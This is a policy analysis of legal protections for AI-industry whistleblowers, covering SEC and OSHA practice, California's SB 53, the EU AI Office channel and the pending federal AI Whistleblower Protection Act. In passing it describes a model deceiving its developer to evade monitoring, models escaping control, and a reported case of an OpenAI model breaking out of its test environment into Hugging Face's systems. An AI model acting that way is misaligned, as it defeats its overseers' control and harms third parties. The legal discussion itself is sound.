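The SEC needed little more than the wording of separation agreements to act against the shoe retailer Foot Locker. About 148 departing employees signed the agreements between July 2020 and June 2024 to get severance pay. The agreements explicitly let them file a charge with the SEC or take part in an investigation, but made them give up any award for doing so. *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026), dated 22 May, states that the SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the clause, and of no attempt by Foot Locker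 to enforce it. Foot Locker still paid $148,000, without admitting or denying the findings.

The company had started removing the clause in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but missed some of its templates. The SEC's approach is reasonable, even if one can see this as a fine for bad paperwork. An employee who decides not to report leaves no evidence of her decision, so the SEC would rarely enforce the rule if it had to find her first.

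Losing the chance of an award could also matter a good deal to someone about to risk her career, although most people who report something will never receive one. The SEC paid more than $60 million to 48 whistleblowers in fiscal 2025, according to Outten & Golden's *SEC Whistleblower Program Results for FY2025* (2026). That averages more than $1.25 million each.

The hedge fund D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in September 2023 after the SEC (2023) objected to its employment agreements, which barred staff from giving confidential information to outsiders and made no exception for the SEC. From 2011 to 2023, the firm also required about 400 departing employees to declare that they had filed no complaint with any government agency in order to receive deferred pay and other benefits, which the SEC valued at millions of dollars in some cases. Anyone who had secretly reported the firm had to lie, refuse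 to sign and lose the money, or reveal that they had reported it.

Unlike the Foot Locker order, this order identified at least one former employee whom the terms had discouraged, according to Littler's *SEC Continues Attack on Non-Disclosure Agreements and Personnel Policy Provisions*. The fine comes to $25,000 per release, compared with $1,000 at Foot Locker, but it also covered the employment agreements.

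The SEC's whistleblower protection rule also applies when a dispute is settled. In January 2024, J.P. Morgan Securities paid $18 million over confidential releases it had asked hundreds of clients to sign when it gave them a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 (SEC, *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*, 2024). The releases allowed clients to answer questions from the SEC but not to contact it themselves. These clients were customers, not employees, but an AI company would break the same rule if it put that term in a settlement with an engineer.

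Enforcement has slowed sharply. Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026) reports that the Foot Locker settlement was the first of its kind since January 2025 and the first under Chairman Paul Atkins. The SEC's headcount fell by 17% in fiscal 2025, Outten & Golden report, and it has lost hundreds of enforcement employees in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. Gibson Dunn's *Securities Enforcement 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency's leaders describe their new approach as "quality over quantity". The Foot Locker order suggests that they still consider a bad clause worth pursuing, but one case in sixteen months would not worry many companies.

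Because Foot Locker settled, no judge decided whether its clause broke the rule. Another company could argue in court that a clause doesn't impede anyone if it expressly allows reporting and only removes the reward.

Checking contracts costs the SEC far less than investigating a dismissal, since one template can reveal what hundreds of people signed. But contract review detects only the silencing clause. If a company fired an engineer for reporting fraud, then paid her to drop her claim under an agreement with a perfect exception for the SEC, the review would find nothing wrong. It also does little for people who have already signed. Foot Locker's fine went to the Treasury, and the order did not require the company to contact the 148 former employees, although the SEC credited the company with taking unspecified steps to comply.

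### Settlements that OSHA has to approve

The Labor Department can step in before a settlement takes effect. Once an employee has a complaint pending with OSHA, she and the company must submit to the agency any settlement they reach between themselves. This rule covers complaints under section 11(c) and Sarbanes-Oxley. The exceptions are complaints under three environmental statutes, on water pollution, hazardous-waste sites and solid waste, for which OSHA only encourages submission.

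OSHA checks that the employee understood the agreement and signed it voluntarily, that it gives her appropriate relief, and that it doesn't undermine the law she relied on. It won't approve a term that makes her do any of the following:

- withhold information from the government, or refuse to testify
- tell the company before she contacts an agency
- declare that she has never reported the company, or that she knows of no violation
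- give up a whistleblower award, or hand part of it to the company

D. E. Shaw's declaration and Foot Locker's waiver would both have failed this test. OSHA is also wary of broad non-disparagement clauses that apply "except as provided by law", because an employee may not know what the law provides. It asks the parties to remove such a clause or add a prominent paragraph explaining her rights. It may reject a penalty for breach that is clearly out of proportion to what the company would lose.

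Some settlements limit where the employee can work next. OSHA is warier of a ban on working for any firm that does business with her old employer than of a temporary ban on returning to the employer itself. In AI, where the large developers do business with one another, the broader ban could exclude her from much of the industry. The investigator must ask whether she feels the agreement restricts her ability to work in her field and, if so, whether the money makes up for it. The investigator must also consider how strong her retaliation claim is, since a stronger claim makes the ban harder to accept, but OSHA normally goes no further in judging retaliation in a settled case.

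The two sides can still agree to keep the settlement confidential, but OSHA holds a copy that anyone can request under the Freedom of Information Act. The company can ask for advance notice of these requests and argue that the agreement contains confidential business information, so the requester may get little or nothing.

### How to avoid the review

The simplest way to avoid OSHA's review is to settle before anyone files a complaint. After a complaint is filed, the employee can still withdraw it, but the investigator has to ask why. If the reason is a settlement, the parties must submit it for review. An employee who has promised secrecy might give a false reason, such as a new job, and OSHA would have trouble detecting it.

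The parties can also tell OSHA that they have settled but refuse to hand over the agreement. OSHA may then dismiss the complaint without making findings of fact. It records the case as a dismissal, so its yearly dismissal figures include an unknown number of private settlements.

Refusing to submit the settlement to OSHA carries some risk for the company. If OSHA already has enough evidence of retaliation, or thinks other employees need protection, it can keep investigating or issue a merit finding anyway. The risk is low in the first weeks, before an investigator has interviewed anyone, and higher once the file contains a damaging email. The employee also gives up the benefit of an approved settlement, which under most of the statutes, including Sarbanes-Oxley, counts as an order of the Secretary of Labor that a federal court can enforce. If the company doesn't pay under a private settlement,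 she will probably have to sue for breach of contract.

Under Section 11(c), if an employee refuses an offer that the department considers reasonable, the department can settle with the company without her consent. She then loses the right to ask for a review of her case, even if she cared more about a public finding than about the money.

Reading an agreement takes an investigator far less time than finding out why a manager fired someone. OSHA's review of a settlement mainly detects clauses that silence the employee, and its approval doesn't show whether the company retaliated. OSHA's standard agreement has an optional line in which the employer neither admits nor denies breaking the law. It can also include training for managers and a notice to staff, which OSHA recommends to reduce fear among the employee's colleagues, but OSHA doesn't survey those colleagues to find out whether they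 are afraid. The review may also reduce the employee's payment, since a company may offer her less if it can't buy her silence towards the government.

### Powers that no AI regulator has

The SEC and OSHA can already use these powers against AI companies. But suppose the engineer with the bioweapon result settles before she files anything, and her agreement lets her talk to any government agency. The SEC then has no clause to penalise and OSHA has no file on her case, so neither is likely to ask whether the company fired her because of her warning.

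If she had worked at a nuclear plant, the NRC could have investigated her dismissal after she settled, and fined the company if it found retaliation. No AI regulator now has that power. None can send inspectors to find out whether staff are afraid to raise concerns, or publish such a finding in a letter and press the company for a plan to address it. None can order a company to check its planned dismissals for retaliation, as the NRC ordered TVA to do.

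Much of the NRC's leverage comes from its power to license nuclear plants, which can't operate without its approval. An American AI developer needs no licence to train or release a model, but a legislature could let a regulator interview staff without creating a licensing system. Interviewing is probably the most useful NRC power to copy, because the regulator wouldn't have to prove anyone's motive. A regulator with this power could have asked Beiermeister's former colleagues at OpenAI whether they still felt free to oppose a product launch, without deciding why the company had fired her. Interviews would work less well in a safety team of five, where a manager reading the regulator's letter could probably guess who had said what.

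## California's SB 53 and the EU reporting channel

California's SB 53 gives some AI employees a protected way to go to the state themselves, although California has not given any regulator the NRC's power to interview staff. The law protects certain reports of danger even when nobody has broken a rule. It has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier artificial intelligence models and whistleblower protections*. The engineer with the bioweapon result could use it if her employer, her job, the danger and the person she tells all meet the law's definitions.

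### Which developers and employees it covers

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The ban on retaliation applies to all frontier developers, but only large ones have to set up an anonymous reporting channel.

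Companies don't always publish how much computing power they use, so outsiders can't be sure which ones SB 53 covers. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* named only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. xAI probably now qualifies as a large one too, because SpaceX bought it in February and the law counts affiliates' revenue.

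The main protection is for a "covered employee", someone responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), causing injury or loss of property
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and it injures or kills someone
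- outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk

The Institute points out that this could include anyone who works on information security, since they help guard the model weights. But a court could also read it as covering only a few people on the safety team.

A company's own notices may help settle whether an employee is covered. A frontier developer must tell covered employees about their rights, either by displaying a notice at work or by sending each of them a written notice every year and getting an acknowledgement. If a company sends an engineer the written notice, it will have trouble arguing later that she wasn't covered.

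### What counts as a catastrophic risk

A covered employee can report a breach of SB 53 or a "specific and substantial danger" to the public arising from a catastrophic risk, if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. She can tell the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or a covered colleague authorized to investigate or correct the problem.

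A risk is catastrophic if it is foreseeable and material, and if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
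- escape the control of its developer or user

The law excludes information that anyone could find in much the same form without an AI model. If the evaluator's model only repeats what is in a library textbook, the law doesn't cover her report. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

These conditions exclude some very serious dangers. The Institute notes that a cyberattack directed by a human doesn't count, however large. A model that might cause hundreds of deaths in separate incidents wouldn't count either. OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister just after the law took effect, but her reported objections to adult mode would not have met the conditions.

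The law sets a minimum size for the possible harm but not a minimum probability. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 2% chance that a model will help someone kill 5,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 100, though the most likely number is zero. Most people would call that risk material, but the law doesn't define "material", and a company could dispute that the risk qualifies.

SB 53 protects an evaluator who reports a foreseeable danger before anyone gets hurt, even if she turns out to be wrong, as long as she had good grounds. Some critics read the law more narrowly. The San Francisco Public Press reported that it protects employees only if their concerns involve harm that has already happened or correctly predict a catastrophe. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident do require actual harm, but that list determines which jobs are covered, not what employees can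 report.

### Three people who find the same danger

Suppose three people at a large frontier developer in California learn that its next model gives expert help with a pathogen that could kill thousands. A safety evaluator ran the tests. A product engineer saw the results while preparing the launch. A contractor hired to attack the model and find its weaknesses found the same thing independently. All three write to the Attorney General.

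| | The release is dangerous but legal | The release breaks the company's published safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluator | Protected | Protected |
| Product engineer | Not protected: her job doesn't include managing these risks | Protected under section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower law |
| Contractor | Not protected: he isn't an employee | Not protected, for the same reason |

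The right-hand column may prove more important, because SB 53 makes it illegal for a large developer to ignore its own safety policy. The law requires these developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It also bans materially false statements about these risks, unless the company made them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. Before SB 53, a company that ignored its own safety policy may have broken no law. Section 1102.5 now protects any employee of a large developer who reports such a violation.

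How much this helps the product engineer depends on what the company promised. If the company promised in its framework to block dangerous biology questions before any release, she can compare that promise with the test results. If it promised only to "consider appropriate mitigations", she may have nothing to report. The company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

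The contractor could argue that he is really an employee. The Institute thinks this argument might work for someone on a long-term, full-time contract with one company, but it is much less likely to work for a specialist firm that tests models for several developers. Ganz and Koch warn that a nondisclosure agreement can stop such a firm from taking its concerns to a regulator, or even to the developer's board.

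None of the three has clear protection under SB 53 for going to a journalist, even if the danger is imminent.

### The anonymous channel

A large developer must let covered employees report these dangers and violations internally and anonymously. It must update the reporter every month on its investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone the report accuses.

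This could help an evaluator whose manager has been ignoring her, because directors who receive four reports a year about the same unfixed problem can't easily claim that nobody told them. But the company might still work out who she is. If only six people saw a test result, an anonymous report about it has six possible authors, and the Institute notes that SB 53 doesn't explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify the author.

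She could also use the channel properly and still have no retaliation claim, because using it requires only a good-faith belief, while the ban on retaliation requires reasonable cause. For example, an employee who sincerely but carelessly misreads a test result has a good-faith belief but lacks reasonable cause.

### What a dismissed evaluator could win

SB 53 extends the two-step test from Lawson's case to reports of danger. If the company fires the evaluator, she must first show the court that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove that it would have fired her anyway.

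SB 53's rules on temporary court orders may matter more. The evaluator can ask for an order while her case continues, and the court must grant appropriate relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge has to consider whether her treatment might frighten her colleagues. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If the judge puts her back on the payroll, she can afford to wait for a ruling instead of accepting a poor settlement.

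The law is less clear about money. An employee who wins can recover her legal fees, but *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) points out that the law doesn't spell out back pay, compensation or punitive damages. The Institute expects a successful employee would get damages anyway. She could probably also bring a common-law claim that her dismissal violated the public policy set out in SB 53. Luskin adds that the law leaves arbitration agreements in place, so the company may be able to move the dispute out of public view.

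California's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. Other breaches of SB 53, including a failure to follow its own framework, can cost a large developer up to $1 million each. A company that promised in its framework not to retaliate might therefore face the larger penalty for breaking that promise, which gives companies a reason to leave it out.

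SB 53 bars a frontier developer from entering into a contract, including a settlement, that stops a covered employee from making a protected report to the government. The developer can still pay her to keep her dismissal secret from the public, and SB 53 doesn't require any agency to review the deal. A company might argue that the ban no longer protects her once she has left, since the law defines a covered employee as "an employee" and doesn't mention former ones. That argument could well fail, because the legislature told courts to interpret the law liberally.

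### How the bill lost its contractors

State Senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to the Public Press, SB 1047 would have protected contractors, advisers and board members as well as employees. After the veto, Newsom appointed an expert panel, whose June 2025 report, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, also favoured covering contractors and third parties, the Public Press reported.

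The panel was more tentative about what people could report, writing that legislators "may consider" protecting good-faith reports of risks that break no law. SB 53 partly followed this advice, but it protects a much narrower group of people than the panel suggested.

In the spring the bill protected employees in general and set the threshold for a reportable danger at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025). By July it also covered contractors. It barred developers from gagging outside firms that assessed catastrophic risks, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). The committee's amendments lowered the threshold from 100 people to 50.

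Most of the narrowing came between 2 and 5 September, days before the final votes. The new text dropped contractors and limited the main protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of 11 September, stated that outside testers and auditors would have no protection. The definition of catastrophic risk also became narrower. It no longer included harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct" or models that merely assisted in a cyberattack, as it had in July.

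Nobody has publicly said who asked for these changes. Wiener told the Public Press that he couldn't recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. Wiener had discussed the bill with TechNet, an industry group, and his spokesman said Anthropic gave "technical assistance", but neither fact shows who wanted contractors removed.

### Is a narrow law better?

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a co-sponsor of the bill, defended the compromise. He told the Public Press that if too many people had protection, more of them would use it unfairly against companies. He also said the developers wanted to protect their trade secrets and avoid public disputes with whistleblowers.

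SB 53 protects only reports made to officials or inside the company, and California exempts covered employees' reports from its public records law. This weakens the trade-secret argument against protecting contractors, because letting a contractor write to the Attorney General would reveal a secret to a few more civil servants, not to a rival.

Business groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to any protection for reports of danger. They argued that existing law is clear because it protects reports of illegal conduct, while researchers can reasonably disagree about what is dangerous. They also wrote that Sarbanes-Oxley already protects employees who report "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety", but that law covers only fraud.

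A better reason for limiting the law to safety staff is their expertise. If thousands of employees could report any alarming chatbot answer as a catastrophic risk, an office with one AI expert would struggle to find the serious warnings. But the reasonable-cause requirement already excludes careless reports. Expertise is also a poor reason to leave out contractors the company hired to find dangers, so their exclusion is harder to defend than the others.

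The Public Press found that, unlike SB 53, federal whistleblower laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and have no mass-casualty threshold. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to know how much damage a risk would cause. She overstates what the employee has to prove, but an employee deciding whether to risk her job may well make the same mistake.

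Ganz and Koch instead object that although SB 53 makes companies publish summaries of their risk assessments, it doesn't oblige them to report each specific danger they find in a released model before it causes harm. That leaves the reporting to employees, who could lose their income as a result. Ganz and Koch would prefer the state to demand more detailed assessments from companies, so that fewer people had to become whistleblowers.

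New York protects staff more broadly. Its legislature first passed the RAISE Act, an AI safety law, with its own protections for employees and contractors. The state now relies on its existing whistleblower law instead, the Public Press reported. That law protects reports of "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and the Institute notes that it covers contractors and serious harm to even one person. The product engineer and the contractor would therefore have a better chance in New York. It is unconfirmed whether Illinois's SB 315 adds any protection for staff, but the state's general law already covers good-faith reports of such dangers.

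### Use so far, and what the state will publish

It is unconfirmed whether anyone has sued under SB 53's whistleblower provisions, how many reports the Attorney General has received, or whether the office has issued guidance. Ganz and Koch wrote that the office had announced it was hiring an AI expert, which would at least help it understand a report about a bioweapon test.

From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year about the reports from covered employees that the office has reviewed since the previous edition. The law doesn't require the publication to mention retaliation, lawsuits or settlements.

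Suppose 20 covered employees raise bioweapon concerns with their managers in one year. Five of them also write to the Attorney General, whose staff review four of the letters in time for that year's published count. The companies fire two of the five and settle with both. The published count would be four, and readers would not learn about the two dismissals, the two settlements, or the 15 people who reported only to their managers.

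The figures will also omit reports that went only to a federal authority and reports from people outside the covered group, such as a product engineer who relies on section 1102.5. A low number would be as hard to interpret as a low number of internal complaints. The Attorney General must leave out anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality or a company's trade secrets. Because there are only a few frontier developers, even "one report about a model escaping control" might identify the company and the team.

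The Attorney General could make the report more useful by asking people, a year after they wrote in, whether they still had their jobs and whether they had signed a settlement. SB 53 does not forbid publishing the totals. If five of the 12 people who wrote in had since left under confidential agreements, legislators would have a good reason to ask about retaliation, although the totals alone would not show whether any had occurred.

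### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act, opened an online whistleblowing tool on 24 November 2025. People with a professional connection to a model's developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the Act. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, and the office can still reply and ask them questions through the tool.

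Legal protection for reporting breaches of the AI Act came later than the tool. The EU Whistleblower Directive, which member states had to write into national law by December 2021, originally covered breaches in areas such as product safety and consumer protection. Article 87 of the AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the Act, from 2 August 2026. For the tool's first eight months, the directive protected its users only if the breach they reported also fell into one of the original areas.

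The directive covers many more people than SB 53. It protects employees, contractors, trainees, board members, job applicants and former staff, as well as relatives who might suffer at work because of a report. The three people who found the pathogen problem could all qualify if they worked in Dublin instead of San Francisco and had reasonable grounds to believe their information was true. Once they showed that they had made a report and then suffered harm, the employer would have to prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. An arbitration agreement signed before the dispute can't take these rights away.

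Unlike SB 53, the directive protects some disclosures to the press. An employee can go public if she has already reported to the authorities and they have not acted in time, or if she reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

The EU channel's main limit is that it covers breaches of law, not dangers that break no law. This matters less than it would in America, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. An engineer who learns that her company has ignored a bioweapon risk can often describe that as a breach. The Act presumes that a model is in the most powerful group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

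People outside Europe can use the tool, but the directive works through national employment laws, so it would probably not help someone fired in California. Devin Kim alleges that a manager at xAI misrepresented a model to avoid EU tests. An xAI engineer in Palo Alto who discovered something similar today could report it to the AI Office anonymously. If xAI identified and fired her, SB 53 would not protect that report, because the AI Office is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority. She would be safer if she also reported the same facts to the Attorney General, provided they suggested a breach of Californian law. The directive does not cover DeepMind's staff in London either, because Britain has left the EU.

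The number of people who have used the tool is unconfirmed. Under the directive, member states are to send the Commission yearly figures, where they have them, on the reports their authorities receive and the investigations that follow. These figures don't have to include how many of the people who reported lost their jobs or settled.

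## The AI Whistleblower Protection Act and proposals on settlements

The US Congress's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a pending bill numbered S. 1792, would protect many of the people SB 53 leaves out. Senator Chuck Grassley, the Iowa Republican who questioned OpenAI about its exit agreements in 2024, introduced it on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would protect private-sector workers across the country who report a danger from AI, even when nobody has broken a law, but it would do much less about private settlements.

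### Who could use it

The bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors of any business that pays them for work. It sets no minimum for the business's revenue or computing power, so it would apply to a small start-up and to a hospital that uses AI to read scans. In California, the safety evaluator, product engineer and contractor who found the same pathogen problem have very different rights. The federal bill would protect all three, as long as the developer paid the contractor directly.

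That condition excludes some people who are well placed to spot a dangerous model. Developers sometimes give independent organisations early access to a model without paying them. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI and the think tank CARMA, point out that a researcher at such an organisation has no employment relationship with the developer. The bill would stop her own employer from punishing her, but the developer could still cut off her access. They propose protecting anyone who has access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

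Congress has fixed a similar gap before. In the early years of Sarbanes-Oxley, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary of a listed company. Grassley, who had co-written the provision, objected, and Congress amended it in 2010. Four years later, the Supreme Court ruled that the provision also covered employees of a listed company's contractors. Outside evaluators might have to wait as long for a correction.

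### What counts as a danger

A worker could report any of these, as long as she had a reasonable belief:

- a violation of federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI
- a security lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise get hold of state-of-the-art AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security

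The bill's danger standard has no minimum death toll, unlike SB 53's. Federal employees have had the same standard for decades. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026) that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. They give the example of an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned the government, it is unclear whether any current law would have protected her. The bill probably would have if OpenAI had ignored the risk.

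The word "specific" would still limit which reports the bill protects. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) expect that it would not protect reports of highly speculative future harms. An evaluator with a bad test result has something specific to report, but a researcher who thinks her company is generally moving too fast may not. Several people who signed the 2024 open letter had worries closer to the researcher's.

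A bigger problem is the condition that the company must have failed to "appropriately respond". Gitau and colleagues call this unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that a worker would have to prove both the danger and the poor response, and that a company could use any response, even a cosmetic one, as a defence.

The first part of this seems overstated, because she would need only a reasonable belief that the response was inadequate. But the condition also creates a timing problem. Suppose the engineer with the bioweapon result emails her manager an hour after the test, and the company fires her the next morning. Its lawyers could argue that she had reported a danger but not a failure to deal with it, because the company had not yet had time to respond. A judge might reject that argument, but safety staff make reports like this every week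 and shouldn't have to depend on a judge doing so.

The part on violations is too narrow because it leaves out state law. A report that a developer had broken the safety framework it published under SB 53 would not count. Gitau and colleagues would add state laws on AI. The part on violations is also too broad because, read literally, it covers any federal offence committed while a company was using AI. A warehouse worker could claim protection for a complaint about unpaid overtime because AI software had scheduled her shifts. Courts would probably require a closer connection to AI, but employers can fairly object to the wording.

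### Whom she could tell

Under S. 1792, a whistleblower could report to a supervisor, a colleague with authority to investigate, the Attorney General, a regulatory or law-enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Sarbanes-Oxley has a similar list but includes only federal agencies. S. 1792 omits the word "federal", so a report to a state regulator might also be protected. Gitau and colleagues propose naming state regulators explicitly.

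The bill doesn't protect disclosures to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect a worker who goes public if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is imminent. Ganz and Koch (2026) advise against this in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide for legislators from the same month, because it would be unprecedented in the United States. Ganz and Koch also worked on the Gitau analysis, so AIWI has published opposite recommendations. "Unprecedented" is slightly too strong, since OSHA already treats press contact about an unsafe workplace as protected. But a bill that needs votes from both parties is probably more likely to pass without a clause protecting disclosures to the press.

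The bill also gives no immunity for handing over confidential files, and it protects only a "lawful act" of reporting. The existing trade-secret immunity covers only reports of suspected violations of law. If the engineer reports a danger that breaks no law and attaches her test results, her employer couldn't legally fire her for the report but might sue her over the attachment. Ganz and Koch recommend immunity from civil and criminal liability for protected disclosures, which would largely solve this problem.

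### The Labor Department and the courts

A worker who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department under procedures that Congress wrote for airline employees. These procedures include the contributing-factor test, which favours workers. If the department did not issue a final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could take her case to a federal court and ask for a jury trial.

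An engineer would have to complain to the department before she could sue. The bill sets no separate deadline for that complaint, but the airline procedures allow 90 days, half the time she would have under Sarbanes-Oxley. If she were fired on 1 March, she would probably have until 30 May. Legal 500 reports that the bill gives whistleblowers six years to file a claim, and Gitau and colleagues also give six years as the basic limit, but that limit applies to the lawsuit. An engineer who relied on it could miss the complaint deadline and lose her claim.

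Gitau and colleagues also want temporary court orders that would keep a worker in her job while her case continues. The airline procedures partly do this, because the department can order a company to take her back as soon as it finds merit, even if the company objects. But OSHA finds merit in only 1 or 2 cases in 100, so very few people would benefit.

Foreign staff are in the hardest position. Many AI engineers hold H-1B visas, which depend on an employer's sponsorship, and after losing a job they usually have at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change their status or leave. An engineer who complained on the day she was fired might have to leave the country about four months before she could go to court. Gitau and colleagues propose letting her stay and work for up to two years, renewable while her complaint is pending, if she can credibly show that she lost her visa because of retaliation.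 Some people would file weak complaints to get those two years. The proposal would also bring immigration into a bill that has so far attracted support from both parties.

### Back pay when half of pay is equity

Under the bill, a worker who wins her case would get her job back with her old seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, compensation, and her legal costs. The bill doesn't mention equity. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data that put median total pay for Anthropic engineers at about $557,000 a year, 44–57% of it in equity. Courts disagree about whether unvested equity counts as lost pay, and in *Shah v. Skillz Inc.* a court held that stock options are not wages.

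Doubling the lost salary hides some of this problem. If half of an engineer's $557,000 annual pay is salary and she is out of work for a year, twice her lost salary is $557,000, the same as she would have earned. But if the dismissal also cancels earlier share grants now worth $3 million, that award would cover less than a sixth of her loss. Long-serving staff with large early grants would be the worst protected, and they often know the most. Adding the words "including equity" would help them more than doubling their lost salary does.

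The bill doesn't provide for fines either. Gitau and colleagues propose a penalty of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue for each violation, or up to $50 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion. SB 53's maximum penalty for retaliation is $10,000. Gitau and colleagues would also make deliberate retaliation a crime, with up to five years in prison if the worker had reported a serious danger. They expect few prosecutions and hope the threat alone would restrain managers. The threat might also make managers reluctant to admit anything, which would make settlements harder to reach.

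### Trade secrets, leaks and weak claims

As of June 2025, Bullock and Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI had seen no substantial industry opposition to the bill. To comply, a company would only have to refrain from retaliating against whistleblowers. It would not have to delay a product or adopt any particular safety practice.

They still worry that an overly broad law could let a disgruntled employee pass technical secrets to a competitor. Like SB 53, the bill protects only reports made to the government or within the company, which seems to address that worry well enough for ordinary commercial secrets.

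It's less convincing for security. A detailed report on how someone could steal a model's weights could also help a reader steal them. Under the bill, a worker could send that report to any of the 535 members of Congress, some of whom may have no secure way to receive it. Congress could reduce the danger by asking people to send sensitive technical details to one secure office, while still letting them tell any member that a problem exists.

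Employers can also expect some meritless claims. An employee who knows a bad review is coming could report a vague danger and then call her dismissal retaliation. OSHA already dismisses nearly 60% of the retaliation cases it closes, so weak claims would usually fail. The company would still have to pay a lawyer to answer them.

Gitau and colleagues want to add a 90-day presumption of retaliation like California's. That would strengthen this objection, because the presumption would cover almost any dismissal of an evaluator who reports problems every month. But the company could rebut the presumption, and a well-run company should have evidence of another reason before it fires anyone.

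### Progress in Congress

The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions. Senator Grassley's office reported in *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in support of the bill. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced a matching bill in the House, H.R. 3460.

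In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Senators often try to attach other measures to this bill because Congress treats it as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They also credited the amendment with covering contractors, although S. 1792 already covered independent contractors.

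On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft with its own whistleblower protections. Sayidali and colleagues praise these protections, with some reservations, for the same basic features as Grassley's bill: a reasonable-belief standard, protection for internal and external reports, and a bar on forced arbitration. They describe protection for reports of danger as the defining feature of Grassley's bill, but it is unconfirmed whether the draft also protected reports of dangers that broke no law.

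Obernolte and Trahan later split the draft into 11 bills, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The draft's safety rules for the most powerful models went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. It is unconfirmed which bill, if any, now contains the whistleblower terms.

The draft could also have reduced the protection staff already have. For three years it would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models, and according to Trahan's office it would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules. If SB 53 no longer applied, a Californian evaluator could lose her right to report a catastrophic risk. Section 1102.5 would probably survive, but breaking a published safety framework might no longer violate any state law, so a product engineer who reported such a breach could lose her protection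 too.

A coalition of whistleblower groups supported Grassley's bill in a letter published by Transparency International U.S. (2025), but wrote that it "only fulfils its potential if we have meaningful AI laws", which they did not expect if Congress blocked the states from acting. This is true of reports of violations, but reports of danger would not depend on other AI laws.

In late September 2026, Grassley asked the Senate to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reported. This procedure skips debate and a recorded vote, but any senator can block it. The bill was still pending on 5 November, so the attempt failed. Who objected, and why, is unconfirmed.

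The attempt is easy to confuse with one on 16 September, when Senator Rand Paul blocked John Kennedy's bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI. Paul said that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). That objection fits a whistleblower law less well, since insiders' reports can help Congress understand the technology. Wider talks on AI safety were also going badly, and on 29 September *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that senators might not even introduce a joint bill before the November elections.

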